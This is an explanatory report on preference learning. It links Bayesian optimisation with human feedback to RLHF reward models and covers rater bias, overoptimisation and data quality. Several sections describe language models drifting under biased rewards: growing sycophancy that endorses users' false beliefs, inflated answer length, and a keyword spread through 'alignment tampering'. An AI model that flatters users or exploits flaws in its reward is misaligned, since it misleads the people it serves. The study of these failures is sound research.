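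### Measured outcomes and the CoExBO guarantee

Sometimes a fact can settle part of the question without relying on preference. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) let users report crashes as well as which of two robot runs they preferred. Standard methods cannot use crash reports, so they often keep trying settings that make the robot crash. The researchers demonstrated the crash-feedback mechanism on three robotics platforms.

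Crash reports can correct a preference for a setting that looks good but fails, if the user notices the failure. The artist who gave a damaged 3D wheel the top rating had a way to report faulty geometry, but he hadn't seen the damage. An automatic geometry check would not have relied on him noticing it.

Measurements can go further by limiting the influence of people's judgments as a search proceeds. Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023), in *Looping in the Human*, developed a method called CoExBO, short for Collaborative and Explainable Bayesian Optimization, for problems such as battery design. Each trial produces a measured outcome, and a person's comparisons serve only as advice about what to test next. Each round has four steps:

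1. Fit one Gaussian process to the measured outcomes and another to the person's comparisons.
2. Propose two candidates. One has the highest upper confidence bound, which is the estimate plus a multiple of its uncertainty, according to the measurements alone. The other has the highest bound after the software mixes in the person's preferences.
3. Show the person both candidates, with an explanation of which features affected their scores, and ask which is more promising.
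4. Test the chosen candidate and update both models.

The software combines the models by weighting each one by the inverse of its variance. In round t, it first adds γt² times the measurement model's variance to the preference model's variance, where γ is a constant the designer chooses. The preference model's weight is therefore at most 1/(1 + γt²), however consistent the person is. If γ = 0.01, this limit falls from 99 per cent in round 1 to 50 per cent in round 10, 10 per cent in round 30 and 1 per cent in round 100.

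Adachi and colleagues call the resulting protection a no-harm guarantee. It says that the ratio between the regret of the candidate that uses the advice and the regret of the candidate that ignores it approaches 1 as the rounds continue, even if the advice is bad. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Each trial measures the true outcome plus random error with a mean of zero.
- There are finitely many options, and the true outcome of every option lies within the measurement model's confidence band.
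- The search is long enough for γt² to be much larger than 1. The paper acknowledges that the search may do worse than the standard method before then.

The expressions in the theorem appear to compare upper bounds on the two regrets, and a ratio of upper bounds doesn't limit the ratio of the regrets themselves. If the standard method picked the best option, its regret would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. The design does ensure that the two candidates converge as the advice loses its weight, so bad advice cannot steer the search indefinitely. But with a budget of 30 trials and γ = 0.01, the advice could keep a weight of more than 10 per cent until the final round.

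The condition on measurement matters most for preference learning. If the measurement is a score from the same person, it contains the same bias, and the guarantee applies to the option with the highest g. If nobody can measure the outcome, as when someone chooses a picture for their wall, the search has no other data to use when it gives the person's judgments less weight.

Adachi and colleagues report that their method found good battery designs faster than eight standard alternatives, which suggests that expert comparisons can be useful advice. But the method's explanation shows people the software's own estimates before they choose, which could introduce a new bias. A person who defers to these estimates would add little information of their own.

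Other methods offer related protection. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) uses the same decay and specifies that "no-harm" refers to long-run behaviour. In *LLINBO* (2025), the adviser is a language model. Even if it gives deliberately bad suggestions, the bound on cumulative regret grows at the same rate as for a standard search, apart from logarithmic factors in one of the three versions. However, the regret can still be several times larger with the same growth rate.

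*Principled Bayesian Optimization in Collaboration with Human Experts* considers experts who accept or reject each proposed trial. The researchers prove that the number of expert answers grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the search relies less and less on the experts.

### Using items with known utility

If measuring every option is impractical, a few items with known utility may be enough to estimate the bias. In the brightness example, f(x) = −10(x − 0.7)² and b(x) = −2x. Suppose the researcher knows the true utility of five images and has learned their apparent utilities from the person's comparisons. Comparisons determine utilities only up to an added constant, so the table sets the two utilities equal for the darkest image.

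| Brightness | Known utility | Apparent utility | Apparent minus known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −1.6 |

The last column falls by 0.4 for every 0.2 of brightness, so the bias has a slope of −2. Adding 2x to every image's apparent utility removes the bias and moves the peak from 0.6 back to 0.7.

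Two of the ten possible pairs provide most of the information. The person sees no difference between 0.5 and 0.7, although 0.7 is better by 0.4. The bias must therefore cancel 0.4 over a distance of 0.2, which again gives a slope of −2. The images at 0.3 and 0.9 also seem equally good, although the brighter one is better by 1.2. In the other eight pairs, the apparent gap is at least 0.8. With s = 0.2, the same image in each of these pairs nearly always wins, so the answers provide little information about the size of the gap.

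Twenty comparisons of 0.3 with 0.9 would typically determine the slope to within about 0.2. If the rest of the session has determined g accurately, subtracting the estimated bias would reduce the average regret from 0.1 to about 0.0002.

In this small example, the researcher could simply recommend the best of the five images. The correction becomes useful when images also differ in contrast, colour and other features. If the brightness bias does not depend on the other features, one slope corrects thousands of images that nobody has measured.

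Without the known items, assuming that the bias is linear would not be enough to correct it. The apparent utility can be written as −10(x − 0.6)² − 1.3, which is exactly the utility of an unbiased person who prefers a brightness of 0.6. The researcher would need a stronger assumption, such as that brightness has no effect on true utility.

The correction can fail even with known items. A straight line has two unknowns, a slope and a constant, so five items leave some room to check whether the line fits at those items, but not between them. Suppose the person also has a bias that is zero at all five items but rises smoothly to 0.3 halfway between neighbours. The line would pass the check, and the search would still end with a regret of about 0.08 after the correction.

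To estimate biases in other features, the researcher needs test items that vary in those features. If the bias is linear in each of ten features, estimating the ten slopes and the constant takes at least 11 items. The estimate goes out of date if the bias changes during the session, and it may not apply to the other items if people recognise the test items and judge them more carefully.

The known utilities must also come from a source that doesn't share the bias. If they came from a panel of judges with the same preference for dark images, the last column of the table would contain only zeros, and the researcher would conclude there was nothing to correct. An instrument can provide independent values for a goal such as matching a reference image, but there may be no independent source for personal taste.

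## Do reward models for language models fail in the same way?

Developers of language models also use pairwise comparisons to learn what people want, on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between a language model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones. If the raters share a bias, training optimizes apparent utility, as a preferential search does. RLHF can also go wrong when the raters are unbiased.

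### How RLHF works

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and raters pick the better one.
2. A neural network called a reward model learns a score r for each answer by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the raters' choices.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

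If π₀ is the starting model's distribution over answers and π is the new one, step 3 maximises

average reward under π − κ · KL(π‖π₀)

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Some developers repeat the whole process in rounds, with new comparisons between answers from the latest model.

| | Gaussian-process search | RLHF |
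|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Usually one person | Many raters |
| Comparisons | A few dozen | Thousands or more |
| Model of utility | Gaussian process | Neural network |
| Uncertainty about utility | Part of the model | Not included by default |
| New comparisons | After every answer | In rounds, or never |
| Result | One recommended option | A distribution over answers to any prompt |

Both methods assume that each option has a hidden utility and that answers depend on differences in utility. A reward model therefore can't separate f from b either, however large the network is.

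### A reward model that knows what it doesn't know

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) links the two methods directly. The method trains a reward model as usual, then applies the Laplace approximation to its last layer, which has about 512 parameters. This gives every candidate answer an estimated utility and a variance. Thompson sampling picks one answer for the next comparison, and a second rule picks the other by balancing how strong that answer looks against how uncertain the outcome is.

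They tested the method on a small language model, with another reward model in place of human raters. After 1,400 comparisons, the best of five settings predicted 59.7 per cent of test comparisons correctly, against 56.1 per cent for ordinary RLHF. After 3,500, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 per cent, but these came from a single run. All five settings beat ordinary RLHF both times, although picking the best one after seeing the results overstates the method's advantage.

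On a test function with two inputs, the hybrid's final error was 44 per cent lower than a Gaussian-process search's. The Gaussian process completed only about 850 questions in ten hours, and with ten inputs it ran out of memory after 650. These limits don't matter in a session of a few dozen questions.

Cercola and colleagues did not test biased answers. The variance they add measures uncertainty about g and is calculated as if everything below the last layer were correct. Their rule can also favour strong rivals, which leads to close comparisons that a small bias can reverse.

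### How training amplifies a shared bias

The penalty in step 3 limits how far a bias can move the language model, but not the direction. For a single prompt, the best possible distribution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/κ)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time. The correction's true reward is 0.5 higher, but raters' liking for agreement adds 0.8 to the agreeing answer, so the reward model scores agreement 0.3 higher.

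| Strength of penalty, κ | Agreement after training, unbiased raters | Agreement after training, biased raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 83% |

When raters are biased, a weaker penalty makes the model agree with the false belief more often. The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees with it. If that were only once in 1,000 answers, the same bias would raise agreement to 2 per cent at κ = 0.1.

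A few extreme scores can reverse training's effect on agreement as the penalty weakens. Suppose one agreeing answer in ten scores 3, the rest score −0.5, and every correction scores 0. Agreeing answers score lower on average than corrections, and at κ = 5 training makes them slightly rarer. At κ = 1, training favours the high-scoring minority so strongly that agreement rises from 20 to 39 per cent.

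Shapira and colleagues also added bias to the comparisons in several ways and measured the gap in reward between answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them, across several models and datasets. The gap predicted whether agreement would rise or fall. This is good evidence of optimisation towards a biased target, but added bias doesn't show how biased real raters are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing human comparisons, in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to win.

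Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Someone must first decide that agreeing with a false belief is a fault and identify which beliefs are false, because the comparisons don't contain either judgment.

### When fresh comparisons help

Reward models can also fail through overoptimisation, even when raters are unbiased. As training proceeds, the language model writes answers unlike those the raters compared, and the reward model may score them too highly. New comparisons between these answers can correct the scores.

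Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds, using a language model with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of the raters and also scored the results. Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds, most of all when each new reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far. Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

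The labels in this experiment were right by definition, because the model that supplied them was also the standard for correctness. With biased raters, new comparisons would still fix errors in regions the raters hadn't seen, but they wouldn't correct the shift in the target that the bias causes.

### Longer answers in every round

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured what happens over repeated rounds without such a perfect judge. (This is not the Kim who wrote the student report.) They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 comparisons, then ran four rounds with 5,000 new prompts each. In one method, a separate reward model labelled the new pairs, and in another, the language model labelled its own.

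| Model | Average answer length, in characters | Length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning from comparisons | 901 | 7.6% |
| After the first 10,000 comparisons | 1,409 | 9.9% |
| After four rounds, labels from a reward model | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| After four rounds, labels from the model itself | 2,412 | 14.2% |
| After four rounds of the researchers' own method | 1,187 | 15.2% |

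Other features of the answers drifted too. GPT-4o classified them by style, tone and three other qualities, and the mix of classifications moved further from its starting point under both standard methods.

Win rates rose even after an adjustment for length, so length alone does not prove that the target was wrong. A test with human labels for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness gives stronger evidence. Both standard methods got worse at honesty and harmlessness over the rounds. By the end, the model that labelled its own answers agreed with the human labels only 44 per cent of the time on average, compared with 74 per cent for the researchers' method.

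The experiment shows optimisation drifting away from human judgments. But no person labelled the new pairs, and a model that learns from its own labels can magnify its own mistakes. Human raters' biases could grow at quite a different rate.

The researchers' method estimates which features people favoured in the first comparisons and keeps their proportions stable from then on. This slows the drift but would also preserve any bias in those comparisons. Penalising length directly did little, reducing it from 1,709 characters to 1,689 with one technique and 1,613 with another.

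### Alignment tampering

A reward model can also learn a bias that no rater has. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to write two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you". One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", and the other was poor or harmful and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a comparison.

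Only the winner contained the keyword in 41 per cent of these comparisons, and only the loser did in 0.1 per cent. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79 per cent of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with the keyword in 77 per cent of such pairs. After further training against these preferences, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19 per cent to nearly 100.

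The researchers checked GPT-4.1's rankings with a survey of 20 people, who each picked the best and worst of four answers to each of 50 prompts. In 36 per cent of the 993 usable responses, the keyword appeared only in the answer picked as best, and in 1.3 per cent it appeared only in the one picked as worst. People therefore showed the same pattern as GPT-4.1. The survey checks only the labels, because the main experiments trained the reward models on GPT-4.1's rankings.

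The reward model learned to score the keyword highly because it happened to appear in better answers. The raters were right to prefer those answers, so this isn't feature bias on their part. A Gaussian process could make the same mistake if its kernel used the keyword as a feature. Unlike a feature bias, the mistake would show up in comparisons between answers that differ only in the keyword, and enough such comparisons would correct it.

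Even reward models that penalised the keyword selected more answers containing it, because nearly all the good answers contained it. That result reflects the poor set of answers available more than a wrong target. A cleaner test used two ordinary language models for which the keyword was unrelated to answer quality. Training them with a reward model based on the tampered comparisons raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. The larger increase is good evidence that a biased reward alone can change a model's behaviour, but the smaller one could be due to chance if the test used the same 500 prompts as the main experiment.

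Repeating RLHF for five rounds slowed the spread of the keyword. By then, both answers contained it in 65 per cent of comparisons, so those comparisons no longer trained the reward model to favour it. Answer quality also improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues say it is still unknown whether quality and bias are linked in this way in ordinary training.

### What raters believe about the model

Some studies examine the labels without training a model on them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raters' preferences depend on how capable they think the system is. Participants chose between pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in both videos, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and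 crash, and a third saw neither.

The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group after attention checks. Participants who had seen the crashes chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the result may not apply to typical raters.

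A change in preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Driving fast near a cliff is a good choice only for a skilled driver, so raters should take the system's real abilities into account. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, an error of δ in a rater's estimate of an action's long-run value lowers the trained system's performance by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before.

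In a simulation on a 7-by-7 grid, a system that never acted at random earned 7.9 on average when the simulated rater knew this, but 3.5 when the rater thought half its actions were random. But when a tenth of the actions were random, the system did better with a rater who assumed none were than with one who knew the true rate.

The human study shows only that beliefs can shift labels, and it concerns driving, not written answers. If beliefs also shift labels for language models, a description of the model in the raters' instructions could shift all their labels in the same direction.

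### Do the ratings express preferences at all?

Calling a rater biased assumes that the person has a preference that the bias distorts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings express no stable preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with language models, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items, each rated by one person, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of pairs.

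The paper reports a higher figure, 36 per cent, for PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, but that figure includes pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful. For pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 29 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a similar request 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency does not average out over many raters, as random inconsistency would, because the less consistent raters judged prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

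This does not show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce the same correlation. Removing raters at random from a small group would also reverse some close votes.

The evidence comes from scores out of 100, and a person whose scores all rise or fall together can still compare answers consistently. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They did not train a reward model, and they say it is unknown whether filtering the ratings would improve one. Their results therefore show unstable and possibly biased labels, but not optimisation towards a biased target.

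### What many raters can and cannot average out

The case for using more raters is strong when each rater has a different bias. Suppose answer A is better than B by 0.2, the comparison noise has a standard deviation of 1, and raters' biases about this pair are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The biases then act like extra noise. A wins 56 per cent of the pooled comparisons, and enough raters will show that it is better. Careless mistakes and anchoring on different first examples can cancel in a similar way, and position bias does little harm if the software randomises the order of the answers.

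Now suppose the average rater has a bias of 0.3 towards B. A wins only 47 per cent of comparisons, and a million raters would only measure that figure more precisely. Recruiting a more varied group helps only if the new raters don't share the bias. Kirk and colleagues found that their participants, drawn from 52 countries, tended to prefer longer answers. If this preference is a bias, recruiting from many countries did not remove it.

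Averaging also can't remove an influence that affects every rater, such as misleading instructions or a correlation between quality and an irrelevant feature in the answers they see. It doesn't settle how much weight a minority's strong preferences should have, since pooled comparisons with hidden context tend to follow the Borda count.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking answers directly, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a proof. Open-ended advice often can't be checked this way, so the raters' shared judgment is both the training signal and the only available standard.
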